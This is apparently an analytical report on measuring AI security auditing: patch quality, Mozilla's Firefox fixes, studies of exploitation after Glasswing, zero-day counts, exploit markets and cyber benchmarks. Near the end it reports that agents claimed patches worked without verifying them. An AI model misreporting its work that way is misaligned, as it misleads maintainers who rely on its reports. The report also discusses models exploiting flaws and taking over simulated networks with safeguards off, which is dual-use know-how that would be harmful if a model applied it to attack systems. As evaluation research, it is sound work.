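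The grading is the study's weak point. The two models graded the patches themselves, and their grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (flyingpenguin, 2026) is a polemic, but its complaint about this mismatch is sound. For a Linux kernel flaw, the graders caught only 24 of the 248 patches containing a mistake they should have caught. If they passed all the others as clean, the true rate of clean patches was about 22%, not 26%. Automatic checks can also reject valid fixes. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026), a separate test of five models, found five checks that did this, and correcting them raised the models' success rates by 3 to 7 points.

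The exact percentages are therefore doubtful. Even for correct guidance, flyingpenguin quotes 65.0% from the original August paper, while 1Password's page gives 31%. Both say that wrong guidance lowers the rate to about 15%, so a bad report can lead to a bad patch as well as waste a maintainer's time. The study also had no human comparison. People might not have scored very well either, since the kernel's own maintainers had made the same mistake in their first fix as those 248 kernel patches. The researchers deliberately picked hard cases, so the 26% shouldn't be applied to a one-line repair like the one for the caption flaw.

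An AI patch cost between $2 and $3 per attempt in the study, but it can still slow a team down because someone has to check it. Suppose the team in the queue example spends three hours writing each fix and three hours checking and releasing it, or 240 hours a week for 40 fixes. A clean AI draft saves the writing time, but a bad one adds three hours of checking before the team discards it and writes its own fix.

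| Share of AI drafts that are clean | Average hours per fix | Fixes a week |
|---|---|---|
| No AI drafts | 6.0 | 40 |
| 26% | 7.4 | 32 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 40 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 57 |

At the FLAWED rate the team would fix fewer flaws than before, and even at 80% it would fall just short of the 60 that arrive each week. Faster checking helps a lot. If automatic tests let the team reject a bad draft in ten minutes, it could fix about 45 flaws a week even with only 26% of drafts clean. In its reply to 1Password, Anthropic similarly recommended checks that run the patched program instead of just reading the patch, with human experts reviewing the result.

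### How Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in a month

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025 (Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026)). Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes 271 of these, fixed in Firefox 150, to Mythos Preview and 41 to outside reports. Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about a third each with Mythos, other models, and older methods such as fuzzing.

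That many findings would have overwhelmed most projects. Mozilla coped partly because it controlled every step. It began with a batch of bugs that Anthropic sent in February, then built its own system on top of the fuzzing tools it already had. The system had the model write and run a test case for each suspected bug, which filtered out most of the guesses. Mozilla connected the system to its existing tools for removing duplicates, assigning bugs and shipping fixes, and the engineers who fixed the bugs worked closely with the people running the model. A volunteer project that gets a batch of reports from a stranger has no such control, tools or contact with the people running the model.

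Mozilla also saved work by not arguing over severity. It generally doesn't build exploits to check whether attackers could use a bug. If a bug causes a dangerous kind of memory error that a web page could trigger, Mozilla rates it high and fixes it. It put the 316 bugs its own staff found for Firefox 150 under three CVE identifiers, while curl writes an advisory for each vulnerability.

Staff mattered at least as much. More than 100 people contributed code, so April's fixes come to about four per person, and others tested the fixes and managed the releases. Even so, Mozilla describes long days over several months, so the surge may have relied partly on overtime, which a team can't keep up indefinitely. The team may not need to, because many of the bugs were old, including one that had been in the code for 15 years and another for 20. As in the queue model, arrivals should fall once the old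 code is clean, though Mozilla doesn't think it has reached that point.

Mozilla's 423 is a count of fixes, with no matching count of bugs found but still open, so outsiders can't calculate its remediation coverage. It also doesn't measure how many users have installed the fixes. This is less of a problem than for server software because Firefox normally updates itself, but Mozilla usually keeps bug details private for months after a fix to protect people who are slow to update. This time it published a dozen reports early.

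Some of the work that protected Firefox isn't in the 423. In recent years outside researchers had found several ways out of the browser's sandbox by tampering with shared objects in its most privileged part. Mozilla changed the design so that nobody can alter those objects by default, rather than fixing the escapes one at a time. When its engineers read the logs of the AI's work, they found many attempts to use the same method, which the new design had stopped.

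## Whether attacks fell after AI auditing began

Fixing flaws and installing patches should reduce the number of successful attacks. Nobody can observe the attacks that an audit prevented, so researchers have to estimate how many there would have been without it. In November 2026, Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, made the most careful attempt so far. He used Anthropic's decision to give Claude Mythos Preview to a few large firms and withhold it from the rest.

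### Comparing firms with and without the model

Nearly everyone published more flaws in 2026, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. Mosk uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Suppose firms with the model published 30 flaws a month before they got it and 72 afterwards, while firms without it went from 10 to 12. The second group's output grew by a fifth, so without the model we would expect the first group to have gone from 30 to 36. It published 72, so the model doubled its output. This reasoning works only if both groups' output would have grown at the same rate without the model.

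The 13 firms with early access are IBM, which joined in May, and Glasswing's 12 launch partners, which include Anthropic. Mosk mainly compares them with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. Anthropic's terms bar all 267 from using its models, so none could have joined later.

His second comparison group is 26 large firms outside China, including Oracle, Adobe, Intel and several banks. Some of them may have gained access when Anthropic expanded Glasswing on June 2, so Mosk stops this comparison at the end of May. The cutoff matters for firms like Oracle, which published 67 vulnerabilities a month in April and May and 718 a month from June to September.

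The data cover 177,104 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026, nearly all of them CVEs. The main comparison uses the six months before and after the launch.

### What changed for defenders

The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, and the rise was largest for flaws that can do the most damage.

| Kind of flaw | Average per firm each month before the launch | Estimated growth relative to Chinese firms |
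|---|---|---|
| All | 29.2 | 2.2 times |
| High-impact | 14.5 | 2.5 times |
| Usable over a network, with no account or help from the victim | 4.9 | 2.1 times |
| Memory errors | 8.4 | 1.9 times |
| Flaws that no automatic test can confirm | 15.5 | 2.1 times |

Across all flaws, the increase comes to about 36 extra disclosures per firm each month. The last two rows show that disclosures of flaws such as a missing permission check rose at least as much as those of memory errors, which are the easiest for a model to confirm because the program crashes.

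The second comparison shows a smaller and less certain increase of about 40%. Timing probably explains most of the difference between the two estimates. Even against the Chinese firms, the firms with access were ahead by only about 27% in their first month and 68% in their second, and the larger gains came later.

Some of the increase may also be due to other AI models. American firms could use Claude Opus 4.6, a public model, from February, and Chinese firms could not. When Mosk accounts for this, the growth he attributes to Mythos Preview falls from 120% to about 63%, on top of a rise of about 57% that began in February. The 63% may understate Mythos Preview's effect, because the launch partners already had it in March.

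The new disclosures were mostly new discoveries. If the firms had been releasing old reports, the time between a flaw receiving an identifier and becoming public would have been long. Instead, the median time fell from 75 days to 22.

The firms' own teams found about 4 of the published flaws per firm each month before they had access to Mythos Preview, and 32 afterwards. This is the clearest sign of the model's effect, but it accounts for only about a third of the rise. Reports from outside researchers, who did not have the model, rose from 18 to 54. Most of the growth came from people with no credited finds in 2024, many of whom may have been using public AI models.

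Established outside researchers kept working but turned to other companies' code. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams with at least one credited find in 2024, and those who had specialized in the Glasswing firms' code were as likely as before to report something in a given month. The loss to the Glasswing firms was small, about one flaw every two years for a typical specialist, and part of it may continue a decline that began before the launch.

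Vendors did not fix flaws more slowly either. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes outsiders' findings to vendors, records when it reports each flaw and when the vendor ships a fix. Glasswing firms dealt with these reports at least as fast as before, and Mosk can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package other people's software for their users, still took a median of one day to ship fixes for the firms' published flaws.

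These figures, like the average repair times for Glasswing's open-source reports, leave out flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Anthropic said its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, while Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. The firms may therefore have kept up with public reports while a much larger undisclosed backlog grew.

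### Fewer attacks per flaw, but no fewer attacks

Mosk counts a flaw as exploited within a month if the first public evidence of an attack came no later than 30 days after publication. He leaves out flaws published too recently to have had the full 30 days, because they would look safer than they are.

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month. Relative to the Chinese firms, that share fell by about two thirds, and the share that attackers were already exploiting at publication fell by about 70%. Relative to the 26 other large firms, the share exploited within three months fell by about two thirds, from 1.9%.

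Both before and after the launch, the firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share of published flaws that attackers exploited fell because the firms published many more flaws that attackers did not use, an effect called dilution, so the lower share does not by itself show a big gain in security.

The first row of the table below multiplies the firms' average of 29.2 flaws a month by 13. The other rows add Mosk's estimated 470 extra disclosures, and the last two rows are invented.

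| Situation | Flaws published a month | Exploited within three months | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 380 | 6.5 | 1.7% |
| After, with no attack prevented | 850 | 6.5 | 0.8% |
| After, with half of the attacks prevented | 850 | 3.25 | 0.4% |
| After, with half as many attacks again | 850 | 9.75 | 1.1% |

The share falls by more than half in the second row even though no attacks were prevented. It also falls in the last row, where attackers exploit 50% more flaws than before. A company could therefore report a large drop in its exploitation rate in a year when its customers suffered more attacks.

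AI auditing almost automatically lowers the share of disclosed flaws that are zero-days. Many zero-days become public when someone investigates a break-in and discovers the flaw the intruders used, whereas a model finds flaws by reading code. If break-ins keep revealing four flaws a month while scanning adds hundreds, zero-days become a smaller share of the total even though attackers are no worse off.

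Publishing hundreds of extra flaws a month could have given attackers new ways in, so it is still good news that Mosk finds no sign that they used them. The extra flaws had about the same predicted chance of attack as earlier ones, based on their EPSS scores, and the number with public exploit code rose by about two thirds. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports Google's finding that half of the flaws discovered by AI let an attacker run code on the victim's machine.

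Mosk's explanation is that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most rewarding flaws. If so, publishing more flaws would lead to few extra attacks, but removing flaws that attackers would never have used would also prevent few. An audit would then prevent attacks only by removing the few flaws that attackers would have picked.

Attackers sometimes exploit flaws that AI found. A research agent made by Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software without human help. According to Greig, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication and five more groups within seven.

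### What prevention would look like

If AI auditing were preventing attacks, the number of exploited flaws in the audited products would fall along with their share. The number of zero-days should fall most, because an auditor prevents them by finding flaws before attackers do. Mosk found no significant change in either number.

Six months is too short to see such a fall. Attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the launch. The RAND study of a private exploit collection found that an exploit lasted almost seven years on average, so attackers can keep using old exploits for a long time unless an auditor happens to find the same flaws.

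The numbers are also small. The 13 firms together have about four zero-days a month, or 24 in half a year. If zero-days arrive at random at that rate, most half-years will have between 14 and 34. If auditing prevented a quarter of them, the expected number would drop to 18, which is still within that range. Over two years, the expected number would drop from 96 to 72, and chance alone would rarely produce a total that low.

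Waiting also makes the comparison worse. Many large firms outside China now have Mythos models or something close to them, so researchers can no longer use those firms to estimate what would have happened without AI auditing. The Chinese firms are still barred from Anthropic's models, but they have Chinese ones, which the UK's AI Security Institute judged to be four to seven months behind American models on security tasks. A study in 2028 would have enough zero-days to analyze but might have no group of firms that had gone without a strong AI auditor.

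### How much weight the study can bear

Mosk calls the fall in the share of exploited flaws "suggestive" because so few firms had access. With only 13, one or two unusual firms can sway an average, and Google and Microsoft published about two thirds of the group's flaws between June and September. The disclosure result holds up well, since leaving out any one firm still gives growth of between 2.0 and 2.4 times, and statistical tests designed for small groups support it. The exploitation result is based on far fewer events.

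Anthropic also chose the firms, including some of the world's largest software makers, which might have pulled ahead of smaller companies in 2026 anyway. Mosk found no significant divergence in the months before the chosen firms had access, and when he tested a launch date one year earlier, he correctly found no effect. These are good checks, but they can't rule out something else that happened to large American firms in the same spring.

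The Chinese firms work under different rules. They must report flaws to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. The Chinese total rose after April, from 157 a month to 193, whereas tighter rules would have reduced it and made Mythos Preview look better than it was. A smaller problem is that VulDB, an independent organization that issues many of the identifiers for Chinese products, issued 172 for them in April but only 18 in July, before recovering. That probably inflated the estimates for the summer.

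Attacks on Chinese products also come to light late. Among exploited flaws, the first evidence of an attack appeared a median of 175 days after publication, compared with zero days for the Glasswing firms. In the period Mosk studied, only eight flaws in Chinese products had known attacks within three months, compared with 59 at the Glasswing firms. Eight is too few for a reliable comparison, so the evidence on the number of attacks comes from comparing the Glasswing firms with the 26 other large firms. That comparison covers only flaws published up to May 2026, two months after the launch.

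The number of Glasswing flaws exploited within three months stayed level while the number for the 26 other firms rose, so it fell by about a third relative to theirs. This estimate is very uncertain. Mosk's margin of error runs from a fall of about 68% to a rise of about 38%, so he can rule out a doubling of attacks, but not a moderate rise or a substantial fall. For attacks within one month, the margin of error includes a doubling. "The number did not change" therefore means that any change was too small to detect with these data.

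Mosk has no data on who installed the patches, so he also can't tell how many of the newly published flaws may lead to attacks after his three-month window ends.

### Counting zero-days

Other people track attacks across the whole industry, without a comparison group. The Google Threat Intelligence Group publishes a yearly count of zero-days, defined as flaws that attackers used before a patch was publicly available. The total was 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to Paganini (2026), in *Google GTIG*. The count fell by 22 from 2023 to 2024, when AI auditors did far less than they do now, so a change of that size in 2026 would be weak evidence of their effect.

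There is no full-year count for 2026 yet. The closest figure, from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), includes n-days as well as zero-days. VulnCheck's figures, in Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) and *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026), show a different trend.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Change in the monthly rate |
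|---|---|---|---|
| Google: flaws published and exploited | 127 in 12 months | 141 in 8 months | +67% |
| VulnCheck: flaws with first evidence of exploitation | 884 in 12 months | 495 in 6 months | +12% |
| VulnCheck: exploited within 31 days of publication | 194 in 6 months | About 200 in 6 months | +3% |
| VulnCheck: exploited on or before publication | 256 in 12 months | 116 in 6 months | −9% |

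Attacks are up by two thirds in one row, and the most dangerous kind is down by a tenth in another. Google's count runs two months longer, so attacks may have picked up in the summer. Google attributes the increase to attackers quickly turning newly published flaws into working attacks, "rather than a flood of new zero-days". That explanation is consistent with the small fall in VulnCheck's last row.

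Attackers had used 23.4% of VulnCheck's newly exploited flaws by the day the flaws were published, down from 29% in 2025. But the figure for 2024 was 23.6%, so the fall may be a return to normal after an unusual year.

Cisco's security researchers found a pattern much like VulnCheck's. By the middle of the year, the number of CVEs had grown by 49% and the number of known exploited flaws by 13% (Cisco Talos, 2026).

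Zero-day counts depend heavily on detection. An attack that nobody notices is missing from the total, so better monitoring raises the count even if attackers do nothing new. Google also revises its figures as investigators uncover old incidents, so the count for a recent year is likely to grow. If AI helps defenders investigate break-ins, it could raise the zero-day count while making people safer.

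Attackers' use of AI also affects the count. In May, Google reported what it believes is the first working zero-day exploit that criminals built with AI, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular open-source administration tool. The group planned a mass attack, but mistakes in its code probably interfered. The vendor has since released a patch.

A total also doesn't show when attackers move from one target to another. In Google's data for 2025, attacks on browsers fell to historic lows, while business products made up a record 48% of all zero-days. If auditing makes browsers so hard to attack that a spy agency buys flaws in network equipment instead, the zero-day count stays the same, although browser users are safer. Counts by product would show this shift, and would be most useful for products such as Firefox, whose makers have published how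 much AI auditing they did. A count also gives a flaw used against one diplomat the same weight as a flaw used against a million home computers.

### Breaches that begin with an exploited flaw

Verizon's yearly study estimates how intruders first got into breached systems. In its 2026 report, 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. Exploited vulnerabilities overtook stolen passwords for the first time in the study's 19 years. The figures come from more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026).

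This rise is not evidence about Glasswing's effect, because the data end in October 2025, as Help Net Security notes. If Verizon keeps to the same calendar, its 2027 report will cover five months before the launch and seven months after it, so a single yearly figure would combine the two periods.

The measure is the share of breaches that begin with an exploited flaw, so it can rise without any increase in those breaches. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 breaches in one year begin with an exploited flaw. If better login security cuts the other 800 to 445 the next year and the 200 stay the same, the share rises from 20% to 31%. If auditing instead halved the 200 in a year when other breaches also halved, the share would stay at 20%.

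The figures also depend on how cases are sorted and which cases are included. Security Point Break notes that part of the fall in stolen passwords came from a change in how Verizon sorts its cases. Pesoli and colleagues point out that in the 2025 reports, Verizon's figure was 20%, while the incident-response firm Mandiant's was 33% for cases where it could identify the way in. That gap is larger than Verizon's increase over the following year.

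According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers attribute the rise more to organizations falling behind on patches than to attackers using AI. If they are right, the share mainly reflects how quickly people install existing fixes. An AI auditor could then find thousands of new flaws without lowering the share, and could even raise it by giving organizations more patches to install.

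### What attackers pay for exploits

Exploit prices are an appealing measure because they are set by people with money at stake. If auditing removes the flaws that attackers need, the remaining ones should become harder to find and more expensive. Pesoli and colleagues report that prices multiplied as large vendors hardened their products, and that people in the trade attributed the increase to the extra time and skill that exploits now required.

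The best-known public price list comes from Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates that buys exploits and sells them to institutions. It offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits, up to $5 million for Android, $3.5 million for Safari and $3 million for Chrome.

These prices date from 2024. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* surveyed the public price lists in early 2026 and found that Crowdfense had not updated its list since 2024. The latest public prices therefore can't reflect anything that AI auditors did in 2026.

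Brokers update their price lists slowly even when the market moves. Operation Zero once offered $20 million for phone exploits, while the lists of its rivals Crowdfense and Zerodium stopped at $3 million and $2.5 million. Operation Zero's chief executive said both rivals were probably paying more than their lists showed, according to SecurityWeek. He had an interest in saying so, but price lists are also advertisements, and actual sales are secret.

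Even accurate exploit prices would be hard to interpret, because AI auditing raises them by making flaws scarcer, while models that find flaws and write exploits lower them by cutting sellers' costs. If the two effects are about equal, prices stay flat even though the market has changed greatly. A fall in prices could mean that attackers can now build exploits cheaply, or that buyers have found an easier way in, such as stolen passwords. Government demand, sanctions on brokers and leaks of hacking tools also move prices, and ForkLog's *The zero-day market* describes a second market that trades in leaked tools.

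Exploit prices are also a poor guide to the risk most people face, because the biggest offers are for covert ways into a particular person's phone. TrendAI found that exploits for edge devices, such as the firewalls and remote-access boxes that connect an office to the internet, cost much less. Criminals attack these devices constantly, and 14% of the exploited flaws in Google's count for 2026 were in edge and security devices. The price of an iPhone exploit could double while the cost of breaking into an ordinary company stayed the same.

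## What AI cyber evaluations score and leave out

Attack statistics may take years to show whether AI auditing works. Testing a model gives a result within days, so developers and governments test new models on security tasks and publish the scores. These tests measure what a model can do with prepared problems, and none of the main ones checks whether maintainers confirm a finding or whether users install a patch.

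### Crashing programs with known flaws

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. Google's automatic fuzzing service found the vulnerabilities, and the projects have since fixed them. The model gets the code from just before the fix and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that crashes the program. It gets no credit if the same input also crashes the repaired version, because the input has then triggered a different flaw.

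CyberGym's grading is automatic because the testers build each program with sanitizers, which are extra checks that stop the program when it misuses memory. This limits CyberGym to flaws that sanitizers can detect, mostly in C and C++ programs. Going by Mosk's averages, more than half of the flaws that the Glasswing firms published before the launch were of kinds that no automatic test can confirm.

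The best model in the 2025 study reproduced 22% of the flaws. By June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the benchmark was essentially saturated, with the best models scoring about as high as possible. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and frontier models succeed more than 95% of the time if any crash counts as a success. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated test of finding flaws in source code.

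CyberGym's main task also leaves out most of the search, because the description indicates roughly where to look. When Wang and colleagues ran a harder version in which the model gets only the code, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from about 9% to 3.5%. Pesoli and colleagues argue that replaying known flaws is a good check that a system still works, but a poor measure of discovery.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extends the harder version to 920 flaws and adds a repair step. The model has to find a flaw, crash the program and write a patch that stops the crash without failing the project's own tests. GPT-5.4 did this in 65.9% of cases, but its patch fixed the flaw on record in only 22.2%. Shi and colleagues also count patches for other flaws as successes, which is reasonable because those crashes were real too, but a model that reliably finds some flaw may still miss the one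 that matters.

The score also depends on the budget. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 37.9% of cases with $10 per task and 62.6% without a spending limit. Some of the successful patches only added a check where the program crashed and left the underlying mistake in place.

Neither benchmark penalizes false reports. The model can submit inputs until its time or money runs out, and only the final result counts. Shi and colleagues saw agents claim that a patch had worked without verifying it. A maintainer would have to read such claims, which an automatic grader can ignore.

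### Bounties, exploits and a contest

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) scores models in dollars. A model has to find, exploit and patch flaws in real systems, and each success is worth the bounty for that flaw. The score partly reflects harm, since companies tend to pay more for worse flaws, but bounties also depend on how much the company can afford. BountyBench has only 40 tasks, so a model that scores 50% could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 35% to 65%. With 1,507 tasks, the range would be about 47% to 53%.

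*ExploitBench* (2026) tests whether a model can exploit flaws that have already been found. The model gets a description of one of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages, and tries to build a working exploit with the standard defenses switched on. Its score is the share of 16 capabilities it reaches, ending with the ability to run an attacker's code. One of the main comparisons pools three runs on each flaw, so a capability counts if the model reaches it in any of them. Pooling makes sense for measuring danger, because an attacker can try again, but the pooled score doesn't show how often the model fails.

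Scores on ExploitBench rose quickly. A US government testing center scored Mythos Preview at 57.2 and GPT-5.5 at 40.7, according to Mosk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra, tested without the safeguards that customers get.

The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defense research agency DARPA concluded in August 2025, came closest to scoring an auditor's whole job. Teams entered automatic systems, which were scored on the flaws they found, the patches they wrote and the accuracy of their submissions, so false reports lowered the score. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs so that they had known flaws to check submissions against.

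### Simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute builds small networks of simulated machines and measures how far a model gets in taking them over. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, and the score is the number of steps completed and the share of runs that finish. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. The model started with access to these networks, which were weakly defended and had no active defenders or penalty for setting off alerts.

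The AI Security Institute has since built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. However, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the network still had no security team watching it.

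Models score lower in tests on real products. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes the company's FrontierCyber test, which gives models goals to achieve on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and exploited several previously unknown flaws, but it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none at the top level. A perfect score on ExploitBench therefore doesn't mean a model can break into every system.

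| Test | What earns points | Steps it covers | Cost of a false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | A crash that the official fix prevents | Reproducing a known flaw | None |
| CyberGym-E2E | A crash and a working patch | Finding, reproducing, patching | None |
| BountyBench | Finding, exploiting or patching, valued in bounties | Finding, proving impact, patching | None |
| ExploitBench | Progress toward a working exploit | Proving the impact of a known flaw | None |
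| AI Cyber Challenge | Accurate finds and patches | Finding, reproducing, patching | A lower score |
| AI Security Institute's networks | Steps toward taking over a network | None, since they measure attack | None beyond lost time |

### Two models with the same discovery score

Suppose two models audit the same program and find the same 50 real flaws, but model A also files 10 false reports and model B files 950. Checking each report takes two hours.

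| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 60 | 1,000 |
| True-positive rate | 83% | 5% |
| Hours to check every report | 120 | 2,000 |
| Hours per real flaw | 2.4 | 40 |
| Real flaws found in the first 100 hours | About 42 | 2 or 3 |

A benchmark that counts only real flaws would give the two models the same score. A maintainer with 100 hours would get about 17 times as many real flaws from model A. Under the formula for the cost of an accepted finding, model B could cost more than model A even if model B were free to use.

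The last row assumes the reports arrive in random order. If model B put its 50 real flaws at the top of the list, a maintainer could find them all in 100 hours and ignore the rest. None of the tests above scores the order of a model's reports, although the order matters to anyone who can't read them all.

False reports hurt attackers much less than defenders. An attacker may need only one flaw, and would find the first real one in model B's list after checking about 20 reports on average, which takes 40 hours. A defender who wants to fix all 50 has to check all 1,000. A model that produces a large number of false reports can therefore be nearly useless for defense and still be dangerous.

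Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery probably came from filing fewer false reports and judging severity better, because earlier models were already good at finding flaws. If so, a benchmark that scores only whether a model finds flaws would miss most of the improvement.

### Danger or defensive benefit

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws helps defenders. It also reports that the same ability puts the model over the "Critical" threshold in its own safety framework. Both can be true, because attackers and defenders find flaws in much the same way. Whether the ability helps defenders more than attackers depends on who has access to the model, what attackers could do without it and how fast fixes reach users.

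OpenAI and the AI Security Institute ran their tests with the safeguards off, but the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses to write proofs of concept. The scores therefore overstate what attackers can do with the public version unless they get around the safeguards. They also overstate what ordinary maintainers can do, since maintainers can use the model to review and patch code but not to prove that a finding is real. OpenAI planned to loosen the limits for defenders through its Daybreak program. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, are six to seven months behind the best closed ones, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

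A high-scoring model also adds little danger if attackers already have an easier way in. The evidence on this was fairly reassuring in early 2026 but no longer is. Pesoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to exploit Firefox flaws with Claude Opus 4.6. The attempts produced two crude exploits, which worked only in a test version with some protections removed. Experts who later tested GPT-6 Astra without its safeguards found that it could use previously unknown flaws to run code in browsers with their defenses in place.

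The speed of fixes matters because a defender's head start lasts only until attackers get a comparable model. For example, if a model finds 50 flaws on January 1 that attackers can't find without an equally good model, the defender has until attackers get one to fix them.

| Time until users have installed the fixes | Attackers get such a model six months later | Attackers get one on January 1 |
|---|---|---|
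| 3 months | No exposure | 3 months of exposure |
| 8 months | 2 months of exposure | 8 months of exposure |

The discovery score is 50 in all four cases. The example leaves out attackers who learn of a flaw from its patch, which would add some exposure even in the best case. If attackers could already find the flaws with older tools, the head start provided no benefit, and users were also exposed before January 1.

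The case for a defensive benefit also needs evidence that defenders would not have found the flaws anyway. Epoch AI points out that Glasswing came with up to $100 million in model credits, so some of the rise in discoveries may come from spending more on the search rather than a better model. AISLE reported that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but recognizing a flaw in a piece of code is easier than finding it among hundreds of thousands of lines.

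### What auditors should report

Pesoli and colleagues list 16 items that any report on an AI auditing campaign should include, and Sistany proposes measures for companies deciding whether to ship a product. The table combines related items. Sistany explains how to game remediation coverage, and the other weaknesses follow from how the measures work.

| Measure | Proposed by | What it shows | How to game it |
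|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates, before and after removing duplicates | Pesoli and colleagues | How much the model produced | Split one flaw into several findings |
| Reports submitted and accepted | Pesoli and colleagues | How much maintainers read for each accepted flaw | Submit only the findings that are easiest to confirm |
| Severity and exploitability | Pesoli and colleagues | Whether findings are dangerous or minor | Rate every flaw by its worst case |
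| Supporting evidence | Pesoli and colleagues | Whether others can check a finding | Trigger the flaw in a way no attacker could |
| Hours spent on checking and review | Pesoli and colleagues | The cost in people's time | Leave the checking to unpaid maintainers and don't count it |
| Patches and tests | Pesoli and colleagues | Whether a finding led to a lasting repair | Count shallow patches |
| Time to the first useful finding | Pesoli and colleagues | How hard the search was | Start the clock once the model is looking in the right place |
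| Number of runs and total cost, including failures | Pesoli and colleagues | What a success really costs | Report only the successful run |
| Engineering work on the tools around the model | Pesoli and colleagues | How much of the result is due to the model | Build tools for the exact type of flaw in the test |
| Remediation coverage, with the scope of the scan | Sistany | The share of known flaws fixed before release | Search less and describe the scope vaguely |
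| Deferred flaws, each with a named approver and a review date | Sistany | What a company knowingly ships | Renew the date at every release |

Leaving out failed runs can make an audit look much less expensive than it is. Anthropic reported that the run in which Mythos Preview found a showcased flaw in OpenBSD cost under $50, but someone planning an audit has to budget for all of the campaign's thousand runs, because nobody could have known in advance which would succeed.

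Pesoli and colleagues leave out the age of a flaw, which companies like to advertise. Age is a poor measure of how good the auditor was, because a 20-year-old flaw may sit in code that no attacker can reach, or someone may have found it earlier and kept it secret for private use.

All of these measures describe an audit after it has happened. They would let a buyer compare two campaigns but don't show whether a model finds the flaws attackers would have used.

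### A test on flaws that attackers later used

An evaluation could test more directly whether AI auditing finds the flaws that attackers use. Testers would pick flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and get the code as it stood before anyone had reported them. They would give the model that code with no hints and a fixed budget, and ask for a ranked list of reports. They would then score whether the exploited flaw is on the list and how many other reports a reviewer has to read before reaching it.

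The test below is a proposal, and its results are invented. Suppose testers try two models on 40 programs, each containing one flaw that attackers later used.

| Reports read per program | Exploited flaws found with model A | Exploited flaws found with model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 2 |
| 50 | 18 | 6 |
| 500 | 20 | 24 |

Model B eventually finds more vulnerabilities, but at two hours per report, someone would have to spend 1,000 hours on each program to benefit. Model A is better for nearly any real maintainer. The other reports are not necessarily false, so testers should also check a sample of them and give credit for real flaws.

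CyberGym's harder version comes close to this design. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 only the code containing 142 flaws that became public after its training data ended, and it reproduced 5 of them. But a fuzzer had found those flaws, attackers may never have wanted to exploit them, and nobody counted the reports a reviewer would have had to read.

Leakage from training data is the main difficulty. If a flaw became public before a model was trained, the training data may include the advisory, the patch and several explanations of the attack, and finding the flaw would then be partly a test of memory. The problem is probably worse for exploited flaws, because people write more about them. Testers would also have to cut off internet access, since models sometimes look up the real fix, as 1Password's researchers suspected.

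The evidence on leakage in existing benchmarks is mixed. Wang and colleagues compared models' results on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended, and found no significant difference for any of four models. But GPT-4.1 scored 9.7% on the older flaws and 5.6% on the newer ones, and with only 142 newer flaws the test could easily have missed a real drop. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's score fell from 21.7% to 13.0%, which was also not significant, while Claude Opus 4.5's score barely changed.

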